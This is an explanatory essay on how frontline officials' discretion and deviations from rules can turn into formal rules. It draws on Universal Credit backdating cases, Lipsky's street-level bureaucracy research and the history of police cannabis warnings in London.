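# Frontline Discretion, Automated Decisions and How Administrative Rules Change

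## What is frontline discretion, and how does it differ from the rules?

Frontline discretion is the freedom that police officers, caseworkers, clerks and other public employees have to choose between outcomes in individual cases. An officer who stops a speeding driver can write a ticket or give a warning. A caseworker can accept a late form or send it back. Researchers usually call these employees "street-level bureaucrats", though "frontline officials" is a plainer name. The law deliberately gives them some of this freedom, and they take the rest in the course of their work, whether or not anyone approves.

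A missed deadline in the British benefits system is an ordinary example. Universal Credit, run by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), is the main state benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low pay. *Too late for a backdate?*, an August 2021 article for welfare advisers by Mears and Williams, describes a claimant who claimed late because they were in hospital. The claimant later asked for three weeks of benefit for the time before the claim. DWP refused because it treated the request as a new claim, which could be backdated by one month at most, and it had already paid for that month.

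The written rule is regulation 26 of the 2013 regulations on claims, headed *Time within which a claim for universal credit is to be made* (2013). It requires people to claim on the first day of the period for which they want benefit. Someone who misses that day can still get the money if a listed circumstance applies, such as a disability, an illness backed by medical evidence or a breakdown of the official computer system, and if as a result the person "could not reasonably have been expected" to claim sooner. The official has to judge whether both conditions are met. If they are, the official has no choice, because the Secretary of State "is to extend" the deadline. The longest extension allowed was one month until June 2023, and is now one "assessment period", the monthly cycle over which DWP works out each award.

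For people with long illnesses, the ceiling decides how far back payment goes. DWP's staff memo *UC Miscellaneous Amendments 2023* (2023) gives the example of an imaginary claimant, Doris, who became too ill to claim on 2 July 2023 and did not claim until 19 August. Her medical evidence supports her account of the whole period, but the memo tells the official to pay her from 20 July and refuse the 18 days before that.

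An official with Doris's file could do that. A more sympathetic one might search the records for a phone call in July that could pass as an earlier claim. Another might enter a false claim date to cover the missing days. The false date would be a deviation, a decision that departs from what the written rule, read strictly, requires. It is harder to say whether Doris's is also a misfit case, one in which the strict rule defeats its own purpose or produces a result its makers would reject. The exception exists for people too ill to claim, and the ceiling works against those who were ill longest. But DWP chose the example itself, so it evidently foresaw the result and accepted it.

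### Why officials have room to choose

The standard account of frontline discretion comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Lipsky grouped together teachers, police officers, social workers, judges, public lawyers and health workers because they all deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what citizens get. Their jobs look different, but Lipsky argued that their working conditions are much alike and push them towards similar habits.

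Heavy caseloads are the most visible of these conditions. Lipsky describes legal services lawyers who are responsible for 80 to 100 clients but actively work on only a dozen or so cases. He also cites an observer who found that one court handled 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. A police officer who breaks up a bar fight has no time to find out who started it, and so arrests both people. Adding staff helps less than expected, because demand for a public service tends to grow until it uses up the new supply. Officials therefore have to ration their attention without a rule that specifies exactly how.

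Writing more rules does not remove discretion either. Lipsky says that the regulations of most welfare departments are encyclopedic and constantly changing, so nobody can expect staff to follow more than the basic eligibility tests. Statutes prohibit so much conduct that the police could not arrest people for every offence they see. They have to choose which offences to act on, and adding more offences to the statutes widens that choice.

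Instructions also cannot cover all of the work. No manual can tell an officer how to handle every hostile encounter, and the public wants a judge or a teacher to notice what is particular about the person in front of them. Bernardo Zacka, a political theorist who worked for eight months as a receptionist in an American antipoverty agency, reaches a similar view in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017). He points out that officials must be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful all at once, and that these demands often conflict. An agency can decide in advance how to resolve some of these conflicts, but if it tries to do so for all of them, it prejudges cases it has not yet seen.

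Lipsky adds a reason that has less to do with the tasks. Discretion supports officials' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that officials can help them, so officials defend it. Managers want results and try to limit discretion, but they depend on the same staff to produce those results. For example, police officers who dislike a captain can embarrass him by enforcing every parking regulation to the letter.

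From this Lipsky drew his best-known conclusion, that the decisions of frontline officials, taken together, "become, or add up to" the policy of the agency. On his account, welfare administration holds down the number of people who seek help, although most welfare workers do not openly discourage anyone from applying. Nothing in the statute calls for this, so the explanation has to come from the office routines through which citizens receive the law.

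Lipsky states several limits to the claim. Legislators and senior administrators still set benefit levels and the categories of people who qualify. An officer who processes gun permits has little discretion. A legal services office that let each lawyer take only four or five cases at a time would not fit the theory well. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* is a general argument based on observation and other scholars' studies, mostly of American agencies, and does not measure how much of what people receive depends on officials rather than statutes. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* argues that Lipsky pays too little attention to managers, who have considerable discretion themselves and shape the conditions in which their staff use discretion. The basic idea has lasted nonetheless, and a systematic review by Chang and Brewer (2022) found that the number of studies had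 grown steadily since 1980.

### Discretion that the law grants and discretion that officials take

Legislators who want officials to use judgement can say so. In the United States, the Social Security Administration (SSA) excuses people who miss the deadline for requesting a review of a decision if they had good cause. The SSA's *Good cause for missing the deadline to request review* (1980) gives examples of good cause, such as serious illness, but states that the list is incomplete. It sets no maximum delay. An SSA official who accepts an unusual excuse is using judgement that the regulation was written to allow. The British regulation has a closed list of reasons and a maximum delay, but other provisions alongside it are looser. According to DWP's staff manual, *ADM A2*, officials can accept a claim by telephone whenever the department is willing to, and can allow more than the usual month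 for correcting a faulty claim if they consider a longer time reasonable. A hardship clause gives officials more discretion than this, since it lets them set a rule aside when its effect would be unreasonable. Regulation 26 has no such clause for someone in Doris's position.

Officials take discretion when they make choices that no rule has given them. They can do this because they control things that rules seldom cover, such as which file comes first, what a client hears about the options, and how the facts are recorded. Granted and taken discretion are not always easy to tell apart. On Zacka's first day as a receptionist, the agency had stopped seeing people without appointments, and Zacka turned them away. That afternoon a case manager with a free slot said to send someone over if Zacka thought the person needed it. The case manager had informally granted Zacka discretion, and the clients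 in the waiting room had no way of knowing it existed. Zacka noticed that saying "just doing my job" was enough to hide it.

### What a deviation is not

The term "deviation" is more useful if it is limited to departures from the rules that an official makes knowingly and for reasons connected with the case or the work. Read literally, the definition would also cover mistakes and bribe-taking.

An official who makes a mistake does not know that they are departing from the rules. In the Upper Tribunal case *Martin Paterson v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the lower tribunal had found that DWP's helpline told a man who rang to claim Universal Credit that he must wait three months. If the call handler had the rules wrong, that was a mistake, however much the caller lost as a result. A corrupt official knows that they are departing from the rules but has a different motive from one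 using discretion, as when a clerk moves a file to the top of the pile for money or for a relative.

Interpretation is the hardest of these to distinguish from deviation, because an official who interprets a rule is trying to follow it and has to decide what it means. The Upper Tribunal's *CU v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026) concerned a man with severe back pain who claimed late because he had never heard of Universal Credit. The lower tribunal reasoned only that back pain does not make anyone unaware of a benefit. The Upper Tribunal held that this was too narrow, and that the words "could not reasonably have been expected" call for considering the claimant's circumstances as a whole. It considered them and still refused his appeal. The two tribunals disagreed about what the rule meant, but neither departed from it.

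Three of Lipsky's cases are hard to classify using these distinctions. In one, hospitals of the US Veterans Administration were not allowed to treat outpatients, except for people who needed tests or other care before an expected admission. Doctors put many veterans in this "Pre-Bedcare" category, and very few of them were ever admitted. When the administration began to allow outpatient care, one hospital took 148 patients into the new programme in five months, while its Pre-Bedcare list fell from 122 to 73. Fifty-one patients moved straight from the old list to the new programme. Any single entry might have been an honest misjudgement about who would need a bed, and only the totals show that the doctors were using a fiction, and so deviating. The fiction was also a workaround, a deviation that solves the case at hand without reporting the problem that caused it, because every patient fitted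 the rule on paper.

In 1968, Boston's housing authority adopted a rule to racially integrate its projects. Clerks were to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many staff wanted to keep serving the elderly, poor white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They read the rule's exceptions very generously and told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Project managers failed to report vacancies, and files went missing, though some were probably lost by accident because the office was so overworked. The generous readings could at a stretch count as interpretation, but hiding vacancies could not. Lipsky mentions no bribes, so "corruption" seems the wrong word, but the staff were defeating the rule's purpose to benefit one group.

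The New York case involves a power that the law does grant. State legislation imposed mandatory life sentences on drug dealers, including addicts who occasionally sold a dose of their methadone. District Attorney Richard Kuh began to charge these addicts with lesser crimes than those they had committed, so that the punishment would fit what they had done. Choosing the charge is a normal part of an American prosecutor's job, and on that view each decision was within his discretion. Yet the legislature had passed the law to remove this kind of leniency. Kuh deviated from the rule if it includes the law's evident purpose, but probably not if it is only what the text forbids a prosecutor to do. Newspaper editorials praised him, which bears on whether he was right but not on whether he deviated from the rule.

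### Rules, norms and practices, and when a rule has changed

A rule is a written, authoritative instruction, such as a statute, a regulation or an agency manual. A norm is a shared standard of what people should do, whether or not it is written down. A practice is what officials regularly do. When an officer sees a minor offence and walks on, the rule is the statute the officer has not enforced. Colleagues may share the view that keeping the peace matters more than making arrests, which is a norm. If officers there seldom arrest anyone for such offences, that is the practice. Lipsky holds that patterns of practice are the organisation's policies, which is a fair description of what the public experiences. But a practice lacks a rule's authority, so a new recruit who makes the arrest may annoy colleagues without breaking any rule.

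Widespread deviation from a rule therefore does not yet mean that the rule has changed. A rule can change in three ways, and regulation 26 has changed in two of them.

One is new wording. The amendment of June 2023 replaced "one month" with the assessment period to make the law match DWP's software. DWP's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Social Security and Universal Credit (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations* (2023) explains that the computer system could backdate a claim by at most one assessment period. Calendar months vary in length, so the two limits sometimes differed, and staff had to process those cases by hand.

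A rule's official meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. The Upper Tribunal's *AM v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2022) began when a father telephoned DWP in March 2020 to claim for his son, a young man with autism and a severe learning disability. Nobody on the calls raised the start date. When the mother asked in July for one more month of benefit, DWP refused on much the same ground as in the hospital case. Three judges decided that the regulation does not require claimants to name the period they are claiming for, and that working it out is part of the official's job. DWP's memo on the ruling, *Claiming UC for a past period* (2023), told staff to apply the new reading to days from 1 September 2022, the date of the decision, and the department's old reading to earlier days. According to Blackstone Chambers, the Court of Appeal later held that a claim in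 general terms is enough. An official who refused such a request in 2021 was therefore following the rule as the department understood it, but the same refusal for a day in October 2022 would break the rule, even though its text had not changed in that respect. DWP sends such readings to frontline staff through its manual, *Advice for decision making* (2013), and had issued the manual's eleventh memo of 2026 by 9 November.

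Lastly, a rule can remain formally in force after an agency has stopped enforcing it. This is the least secure kind of change, because the agency can resume enforcement at any time, and it is also the hardest to assign a date to. The rule changes only when the people responsible for enforcement have given it up, openly or by settled habit, so one lenient officer is not enough. Lipsky gives the example of police brutality, which policy forbids but supervisors may overlook to some degree because they believe that officers will not otherwise risk assault. Where overlooking it becomes settled practice, the rule has changed, without any announcement, for the people it was meant to protect.

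### When software applies the rule

Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to machines. Agencies now use three broad kinds of software for many such decisions.

A rule-coded system applies conditions that people have written in advance. The Universal Credit software, with its limit of one assessment period, is an example, and it shows how some discretion passes to the system's designers. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), the charity that published Mears and Williams's article, makes a similar point about the online claim form, which did not ask when the claimant wanted benefit to start. Its *UC backdater* suggests that advisers treat the omission as an official error by the form's designer.

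A predictive model estimates an outcome or a risk from patterns in past cases. For example, it might score each new claim on how likely it is to contain an error, and staff would then decide which claims to check.

A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text and can apply rules stated in ordinary language. An agency could give it regulation 26, Doris's letter and her medical evidence, and ask for a decision with reasons. An agency may let an official override any of the three systems, which means the official can depart from what the system recommends or has already decided.

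## How does a deviation become a rule?

A deviation becomes a rule when someone with the power to write rules adopts what frontline officials have been doing. First, an official departs from the rule in a case it doesn't fit, and colleagues do the same in similar cases. Someone with authority over the rule then learns of the practice, judges it acceptable, and writes it into guidance, a regulation or a statute. The new rule governs later cases and binds even officials who would never have deviated. This feedback loop can break at any point, often for reasons unrelated to whether the deviation was a good idea.

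### Where the process can stop

If the official with Doris's file applies the limit on backdating and refuses the 18 days, the process never starts. Officials may apply a rule because they don't notice that a case is a misfit, because they agree with the rule, or because they have too many other files. Some fear a reprimand. An official who finds a lawful way round the limit helps Doris, but nobody learns that the limit caused a problem.

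Suppose the official pays for the 18 days anyway. Colleagues can copy this only if they hear of it, and an official who has entered a false claim date has good reason to keep quiet. Officials need chances to learn even about practices that break no rule. The political scientist Gwen Arnold surveyed wetland officials in six US Mid-Atlantic states for *Policy learning and science policy innovation adoption by street-level bureaucrats* (2014), and found that they were more likely to adopt new tools for assessing wetlands rapidly when they had more opportunities to learn about them. A deviation probably spreads in a similar way, except that people may want to hide it.

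Colleagues can also arrive at the same deviation separately, because they face the same kind of client. When Norway introduced its pension reform in 2011, the welfare agency told local offices to give only the general information on its website and to leave personal advice to call centres. For *Modification of Public Policies by Street-Level Organisations*, Breit, Andreassen and Salomon (2016) interviewed 45 managers and employees across the agency. They describe local staff who decided how much help to give by judging what each person needed, despite the official division of work.

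The people who write the rules may learn nothing from a practice even when it is common on the front line. In interviews for *Centralized Disciplinary Policy Implementation Gap*, 30 Israeli principals and teachers described the education ministry's circulars on school discipline as impenetrable and irrelevant. They treated the circulars as a "dead letter" and relied mainly on their own judgement. The ministry cannot use their experience to improve the circulars unless somebody tells it what schools do instead. Workarounds, like the veterans' hospitals' Pre-Bedcare entries, are even harder to detect.

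Once the people in charge know about a deviation, they may simply enforce the rule more strictly. In *Reconciling policy dissonance*, Gofen (2014) examined how governments respond when citizens break rules, using cases such as homeschooling, needle exchanges and vaccine refusal. Besides stricter enforcement, Gofen identifies three responses that change policy. A government can adjust its policy to limit the harm without formally approving of the behaviour, reluctantly legalise and regulate the behaviour, or encourage it. The response may shift over time, partly because enforcement is more expensive and politically harder against an organised group than against scattered individuals. The study is about citizens, but an agency has a similar problem with its own staff, because it can discipline one caseworker much more easily than half an office.

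The decision to accept a practice also depends only partly on whether it works. In *Policies as Theories* (1980), the policy scholar Giandomenico Majone says a decision can be tested objectively only if its effects can be separated from other influences, a well-tested theory links means to ends, and people agree on the goals. Where any of these conditions is missing, he argues, people rely instead on agreement about the policy itself or about the procedure for making it. DWP could regard the extra 18 days as fair to someone very ill or as a breach of a limit that keeps old claims out, and evidence about payments would not settle that disagreement.

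Finally, a supervisor may accept a practice but never write it down, and it may then end when the supervisor leaves. Sometimes the person who approves of the practice lacks the power to change the rule. DWP can revise its staff manual itself, but the limit on backdating is in a regulation, so no memo could give Doris her 18 days. And an exception that works well while experienced officials judge each case may work badly as one sentence in a manual. Majone retells a similar episode from the early years of communist Poland, when drafters tried to write laws that any worker or peasant could understand. The simpler laws lost some of the structure that had held the rules together, and courts applied them less predictably.

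### Which deviations lead to change

The most direct research on this question is also by Gofen. *Mind the Gap* (2014) examines "street-level divergence", meaning frontline behaviour that is inconsistent with formal policy. The cases came from education, health and welfare, and both policymakers and frontline workers saw the behaviour as divergent. Gofen compared the cases by whether officials acted for themselves or for others, whether they acted openly, and whether they acted alone or together. Divergence that was open, collective and meant to serve others tended to trigger a change in policy.

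This finding fits the sequence above. People with authority can learn of an open practice, they find a collective one hard to suppress, and they can more easily defend one that serves clients than one that saves staff trouble. But the finding describes a tendency across selected cases and doesn't give the probability that a deviation will succeed. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since officials are more likely to be open about a deviation if they already expect their superiors to approve.

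A deviation that serves others can still be unfair. The Boston housing clerks helped the elderly white tenants they favoured at the expense of other applicants. Thomann and colleagues (2023), in *How street-level dilemmas and politics shape divergence*, accordingly use "divergence" for both desirable and undesirable behaviour.

### Supervisors, courts and evaluations

A deviation becomes a rule most directly when a supervisor hears about a case and issues an instruction for the next one. Gassner and Gofen (2018), in *Street-Level Management*, treat the heads of frontline organisations as a distinct layer of management. Such managers are well placed to see gaps in a policy and can often fill them locally. Sery and Weiss-Gal (2021), in *Social Work Senior Managers as Street-Level Policymakers*, found that material assistance from Israeli social services differed between localities, and that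 managers' attitudes to poverty guided their choices. A change at this level can therefore help clients in one town while those in the next remain under the old practice.

Supervisors can also stop information from travelling upwards. If a manager approves every sensible exception, staff can help their clients and the manager has little reason to raise the matter with anyone more senior. *Policy Goals versus Service Delivery in the Welfare State* (Policy & Politics, 2025) makes the related argument that middle managers in welfare services need the capacity to influence wider service structures as well as individual cases, because otherwise too much effort goes into tailoring services and too little into prevention.

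Appeals work differently because they normally start with a refusal. A person who benefits from a deviation has nothing to appeal against, so courts mostly hear from people whom officials treated strictly. For example, DWP's new reading of regulation 26 resulted from its refusal to pay a family for one more month. If a sympathetic official had paid them, there would have been no case or ruling.

An appeal, unlike a note to a supervisor, requires an answer. But few people appeal, and many appeals end without a ruling that binds other officials. Judges can settle what unclear words mean, but they cannot ordinarily raise a limit that a valid regulation states plainly, so Doris would probably lose.

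Evaluations look at many cases together and can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single file. The political scientist Thomas Birkland gives an American example of how experience can change a program's design. The federal government once gave grants for particular urban problems and set the goals itself. Implementation was less successful than policymakers had hoped, so they replaced the targeted grants with block grants, which let state and local governments choose how to spend the money within broad goals. In this case, policymakers responded to experience by giving others more discretion rather than by writing a more accurate rule.

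An evaluator who looks only at results can mistake their cause. In *The Concept of Implementation*, the political scientist Jan-Erik Lane points out that a policy's objectives may be achieved for reasons other than the policy itself. If frontline officials quietly repair most of the cases a rule doesn't fit, an evaluation may credit the rule with their repairs. Pressman and Wildavsky (1984), in the third edition of *Implementation*, their study of a federal programme in Oakland, resist merging evaluation with the study of implementation. Keeping the two separate is useful because an agency needs to know how officials produced a result as well as whether the result was good.

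### Officials who campaign for change

Some officials campaign openly for a new policy instead of waiting for their practice to be noticed. Political scientists call people who champion a policy and lobby hard for it "policy entrepreneurs", and usually picture them as politicians or people with connections to politicians. *Distinguishing the street-level policy entrepreneur* (Arnold, 2021) belongs to a newer literature on frontline officials who do the same. In 2015, Arnold had defined these officials fairly narrowly, as those who develop or adopt an innovation that improves how they carry out a policy and then try to make it part of their colleagues' daily work. This could establish a new practice without changing any written rule. Later researchers have also included officials who try to change the design of the policy.

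*Policy entrepreneurship on the street-level* (Edri-Peer, Costa Silveira and colleagues, 2023) reviews the only 15 studies that met its criteria, including both of Arnold's articles on the subject. In 13 of the studies, officials wanted to help clients or the public, and in four they had self-interested motives such as defending themselves. About half mention officials who took personal risks. Frontline officials know what clients need and often stay in their jobs longer than politicians, but they have less access to the senior decision-makers who decide whether to adopt a proposal.

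None of the 15 studies concerned the police. Edri-Peer and colleagues suggest that police forces do not expect or encourage officers to campaign for policy changes, whereas social workers learn in training that this is part of the job. With so few studies, the gap could also reflect what researchers have chosen to examine.

*Social workers as street-level policy entrepreneurs* (Aviv, Gal and Weiss-Gal, 2021) gives the most detailed account of such campaigns. It uses interviews, minutes and correspondence to reconstruct three campaigns by municipal social workers in central Israel.

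The campaign over urban renewal ran from 2007 to 2014. Residents of poor neighbourhoods told social workers they were anxious about redevelopment, and a supervisor got permission to appoint a coordinator for the issue. The social workers formed a committee with the city's planners, commissioned an expert report, and arranged for residents to tell the mayor about developers who knocked on doors with offers that people did not understand. Planning officials resisted what one of them called "a social say" in their work. The campaign also stalled when a sympathetic director-general left the city administration. The city eventually required developers to address the social impact of their plans as a condition of approval, and it brought social workers into the urban renewal administration.

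A campaign for women's employment ran from 2002 to 2015. The city had left employment to a national agency, but a social worker helping single-parent families reported that mothers most needed help finding work. Her department surveyed their needs, trained colleagues and brought employers together with local government. The city eventually opened an employment centre, and the mayor agreed to appoint a municipal employment officer.

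The third campaign sought services for migrant workers and lasted from 1996 to 1999. The national government would not provide these services, and in 1997 the mayor refused to fund a study of the migrants' circumstances. The head of the city's social services assigned a social worker to the issue anyway. She found overcrowding, exploitation and a lack of health insurance. Before the 1998 election, the head of services sent proposals to the two leading candidates for mayor. The following year the city opened an aid centre for migrants, the first in the country, and paid for it entirely from municipal funds.

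The social workers mostly avoided confrontation and presented their proposals as ways to help the city achieve its own aims. But at a regional planning meeting, one openly opposed the city's plan for a large renewal project and received a severe reprimand, although the plan was not approved. Another leaked the director-general's hostile remarks about migrants to a journalist.

In all three campaigns, social workers had found problems for which the city had no policy, and they argued for one directly without first bending a rule in a client's file. The closest thing to a deviation was the decision to assign staff to migrants after the mayor had refused the study. Campaigning is therefore better seen as another route to a new rule than as the usual last stage of a deviation. It is also slow, and two of the campaigners headed their city's social services, so not everyone involved was at the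 bottom of the hierarchy.

Aviv and colleagues chose campaigns that had succeeded, so their study cannot show how often such efforts fail. Most of their interviewees were social workers, and in each case one of the campaigners helped to select them, which may have made the campaigners' role look larger than it was. Cohen (2021), in *Policy Entrepreneurship at the Street Level*, recommends that decision-makers encourage such officials, but also asks whether their influence is desirable. These officials are unelected, and one who persuades a mayor may be wrong about what the public needs.

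### Implementation as evolution

Majone and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that officials who change a policy while carrying it out, as they do in all of these routes, have not necessarily failed to implement it. In *Implementation as Evolution* (1979), they describe a policy as an idea that can develop in several directions. Officials are always in the middle of the process, and new circumstances allow them to "actualize different potentials" in the idea. They reason that nobody can work out all the consequences of a policy beforehand, so people learn what it requires, and sometimes what they want from it, by trying to carry it out. Wittrock and DeLeon reach a similar conclusion from Swedish energy policy in *Policy as a Moving Target* (1985). They argue that political and social conditions change so readily that implementation has to change too to be effective.

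Lane objects that this makes the idea of implementation incoherent. To say that officials have implemented a policy, one has to compare the outcome with an objective set beforehand. If officials may redefine the objective along the way and reinterpret the outcome when convenient, there is nothing fixed to compare. The objection matters in practice because, on a loose reading of "evolution", Boston's housing staff could have said they were developing the integration policy when they were in fact defeating it.

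Lane's own distinctions can help keep what is useful in both views. Different people may initiate a policy, enact it and carry it out. A frontline official can initiate a policy that someone higher up then enacts, possibly in a different form from the one the official had in mind. Practice can therefore change every day, while the official rule changes only when someone with authority adopts the change. *Improving Policy Implementation through Collaborative Policymaking* proposes to narrow the gap between practice and the official rule by having policymakers design policies with the people who deliver and use them.

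### A worked example

How much an agency can learn depends heavily on whether officials record their deviations. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

An agency decides 10,000 cases a year, of which 200 are misfits. Officials deviate from the rule in 60 of these and record a reason in 12. They apply the rule strictly in the other 140, and 7 of the people affected (5%) appeal. If each recorded reason and each appeal counts as one signal that the rule may be wrong, the agency receives 19 signals. If officials deviate just as often but record nothing, it receives only the 7 appeals. If they apply the rule strictly in all 200 cases, the same appeal rate produces 10 signals.

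This agency learns more when officials record their reasons for deviating than when they apply the rule uniformly, and it learns least when they deviate without recording why. Each deviation removes a possible appeal, so the agency gains information only if it receives more written reasons than it loses appeals. In the example, 60 deviations prevent 3 appeals and produce 12 written reasons.

The order depends on the appeal rate, as the table shows.

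| Share of strictly treated people who appeal | Signals if officials deviate in 60 cases and record 12 | Signals if they deviate in 60 and record none | Signals if they treat all 200 strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.4 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 5% | 19 | 7 | 10 |
| 20% | 40 | 28 | 40 |
| 40% | 68 | 56 | 80 |

Let *r* be the share of deviations for which officials record a reason, and *a* the share of strictly treated people who appeal. The agency receives 60*r* + 140*a* signals with recording and 200*a* with uniform application, so recording produces more signals whenever *r* is greater than *a*. Officials in the example record a reason for 20% of their deviations, so recorded deviation produces more signals when the appeal rate is below 20%, and uniform application produces more when it is above 20%. Unrecorded deviation produces the fewest signals at every appeal rate above zero.

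The calculation assumes that the people officials help are no more likely to appeal than anyone else. In practice, officials may give way to those who complain most. Suppose that 6 of the 10 people who would have appealed are among the 60 officials help. Only 4 appeals remain, so the agency receives 16 signals with recording and 4 without.

Some signals are also easier to use than others. If 1% of people in the other 9,800 cases appeal, the agency has to sort through 98 more appeals, and the few from people whose cases the rule does not fit may not stand out. A written reason can identify the problem directly, but the agency can leave a note unread, whereas it has to answer an appeal. Applying the rule strictly to everyone brings the agency 3 more appeals a year than unrecorded deviation does, but it also subjects 60 more people to a rule that does not fit their case.

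## Which practices of police, caseworkers and clerks became rules?

Two well-documented practices began quietly and later became published rules: British police warnings for cannabis, and an American immigration practice of not trying to deport some people who could legally be deported. In both cases, managers wrote the rule, which differed from what officials had been doing. American limits on police shooting came mainly from police chiefs, and the Supreme Court later relied on those limits. Clerks who issued marriage licences to same-sex couples did so openly and soon had to stop. Lawsuits later changed the law.

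### Cannabis warnings in London

Until 2004 the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 put cannabis in Class B, the middle of its three classes of harmfulness. Possession carried up to five years in prison, a maximum long enough to give the police a power of arrest. The Act did not require them to use it. An officer who threw someone's cannabis away and sent them home was using discretion. Whether this was also a deviation depends on how strong a duty to enforce one reads into the law.

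Of 150 officers interviewed for *Times they are a-changing* (May, Warburton and colleagues, 2002), 69 percent had dealt with cannabis informally at some point, while just under a third said they always made an arrest. The officers came from two unnamed forces in England and Wales, so the figures may not describe London. One officer had found a small piece of cannabis on a man near a burglary, but threw it away to answer a call to a violent domestic dispute. Local habits also differed, with 62 of 76 officers in one force having acted informally, against 41 of 74 in the other.

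The question covered officers' whole careers, so the answers do not measure how often they were lenient. Leniency had not replaced enforcement either, as the number of possession cases ending in a caution or conviction across the United Kingdom rose from 8,762 in 1974 to 90,857 in 1998.

The Association of Chief Police Officers (ACPO), which coordinated policy between forces, had already issued guidance in 1999 that let officers give a formal warning on the street instead of making an arrest. May and colleagues found little evidence that the guidance had reached the front line. During 90 shifts of observation, they found only one inspector who routinely gave formal warnings. Officers usually saw a choice between an arrest and "down the drain", an informal practice that many of them used and that left no record for the chiefs to read.

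Pressure to change the law came from outside the police hierarchy. In 2000 an independent inquiry set up by the Police Foundation, a think tank, recommended moving cannabis to Class C and removing the power of arrest for most possession offences. Its members included senior police officers. Shiner (2015), in *Drug policy reform and the reclassification of cannabis in England and Wales*, quotes the inquiry's claim that its proposals matched "the priorities already observed" by the people who carried out the drug laws. Frontline practice was therefore one of the inquiry's several arguments for reform. The government rejected the main proposals.

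Commander Brian Paddick, who ran policing in the south London borough of Lambeth, took the next step in the summer of 2001. He started a scheme under which officers confiscated small amounts of cannabis and gave a formal warning. Adults had to admit the offence to get a warning, which the police recorded. Scotland Yard made the scheme a pilot. It needed no new legislation, because the police could already give formal warnings.

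The borough commander asked PRS Consultancy Group to evaluate the first six months, and Drug Policy Facts' *Low Priority Cannabis Violations* reproduces the evaluation's main findings. Officers gave 450 warnings, which saved them at least 1,350 hours, equivalent to 1.8 full-time officers. Support staff saved another 1,150 hours because they had fewer case files to prepare. Police activity against Class A drugs, such as heroin and cocaine, also increased relative to neighbouring boroughs. But Lambeth officers recorded 35 percent more cannabis possession offences than in the same months of 2000, while recorded possession in the adjoining boroughs fell by 4 percent.

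This increase makes the time saving harder to interpret. The estimated saving of three hours per warning is plausible if each person would otherwise have gone into custody. But if officers would previously have let some of them go with a few words, those warnings took up time instead of saving it. If the additional offences were as likely as the rest to end in a warning, about 117 of the 450 warnings went to people whose offences the police would not have recorded at the old rate, and the saving falls to about 1,000 hours. People in Lambeth may also have carried cannabis more openly, or officers with more time on patrol may have found more of it. The totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

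In a survey by the polling company Ipsos, *Lambeth Cannabis Policing Experiment*, 36 percent of residents supported the scheme outright and another 47 percent supported it provided the police spent more time on serious crime or actually reduced it. The pilot ended in August 2002. Peachey (2002), in *Soft drugs policy led to less street crime, more police time*, reported that a tougher national system would replace it, under which police would arrest people who smoked openly or whose conduct raised fears of disorder.

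By then ministers had changed their minds. Home Secretary David Blunkett told a parliamentary committee in October 2001 that he intended to move cannabis to Class C. In the Hansard debate *Drugs Strategy* (2001), a junior minister repeated the plan to seek expert advice on the change. Blunkett announced his intention about five months before the Lambeth evaluation appeared, although The Independent later reported that he would consider the results before relaxing the law. Shiner gives more weight to politics, noting that Labour had just won a second large majority, the press had received the inquiry well, and several leading Conservatives had admitted to smoking cannabis or called for reform. The Lambeth scheme showed that warnings were workable, but it probably did not cause the decision.

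Cannabis moved to Class C in January 2004. Senior police officers and parts of the media had objected to losing the power of arrest, so the government kept that power and raised the maximum sentence for supplying Class C drugs from five years to 14. ACPO told officers to give adults a street warning for simple possession unless there were aggravating circumstances, and to arrest offenders under 18. Shiner writes that this presumption "formalised existing police practice", but that practice was the heavy use of cautions, a formal disposal given after arrest. Officers who had been throwing cannabis away without recording it now had an official procedure to follow.

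Some practices came after the rule. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Policing cannabis as a Class C drug* reports that police gave 27,520 street warnings in the last nine months of 2004, and roughly estimates that warnings saved 269,327 officer hours in their first year. Some officers still dealt with cannabis informally, though many said they did so less now that they could give a warning. The interviews took place in the same four areas as the earlier study. Almost three-fifths of the officers interviewed thought the government had been wrong to reclassify cannabis, so the front line there is unlikely to have campaigned for the new rule.

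In *Looking the Other Way*, Warburton, May and Hough (2005) suggested that formal warnings might replace informal ones and so bring more people into official contact with the police, which criminologists call "net-widening". A government target made this more likely, because the Home Office counted each street warning as an offence brought to justice, giving officers a quick way to improve their force's figures. Shiner shows that recorded possession offences for all drugs rose from around 100,000 a year before the change to around 200,000 by 2007/08, while fewer people were reporting drug use in surveys.

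In January 2009 ministers moved cannabis back to Class B, against the advice of their expert council. ACPO's guidance on warnings had taken effect together with the earlier reclassification in 2004, but ACPO kept it after the reversal. The instruction that officers used on the street stayed largely the same, although a penalty notice became available for a second offence.

The warning still exists, but the police now seldom use it. The Sentencing Council's *Cannabis or khat warning* describes it as a locally recorded disposal that is not a conviction, and the *Outcomes framework guidance 2026* retains it as an official outcome. But DB Recovery Resources' *Drug and alcohol prosecutions*, a summary of Ministry of Justice figures, reports that such warnings fell by 93 percent between the years ending June 2019 and June 2024. Other ways of avoiding court have partly replaced them. The College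 of Policing describes one scheme that uses community resolutions, agreements that can refer a person to local support, instead of cautions and charges. In London the police dealt with 63 percent of drug possession offences out of court in 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS Drugs Action Plan 2026-2028*.

The political argument has also resumed. In 2025 the independent London Drugs Commission found that cannabis's Class B status was disproportionate to the harm the drug can do (Mayor of London, *The London Drugs Commission*). Mayor Sadiq Khan backed calls to decriminalise possession of small amounts, but Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, opposed them (ITV News, *Sadiq Khan says current cannabis rules 'cannot be justified'*, 2025). Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since rejected decriminalising drugs, a position that the campaign group Transform criticises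 in *Why the PM must reconsider decriminalisation*.

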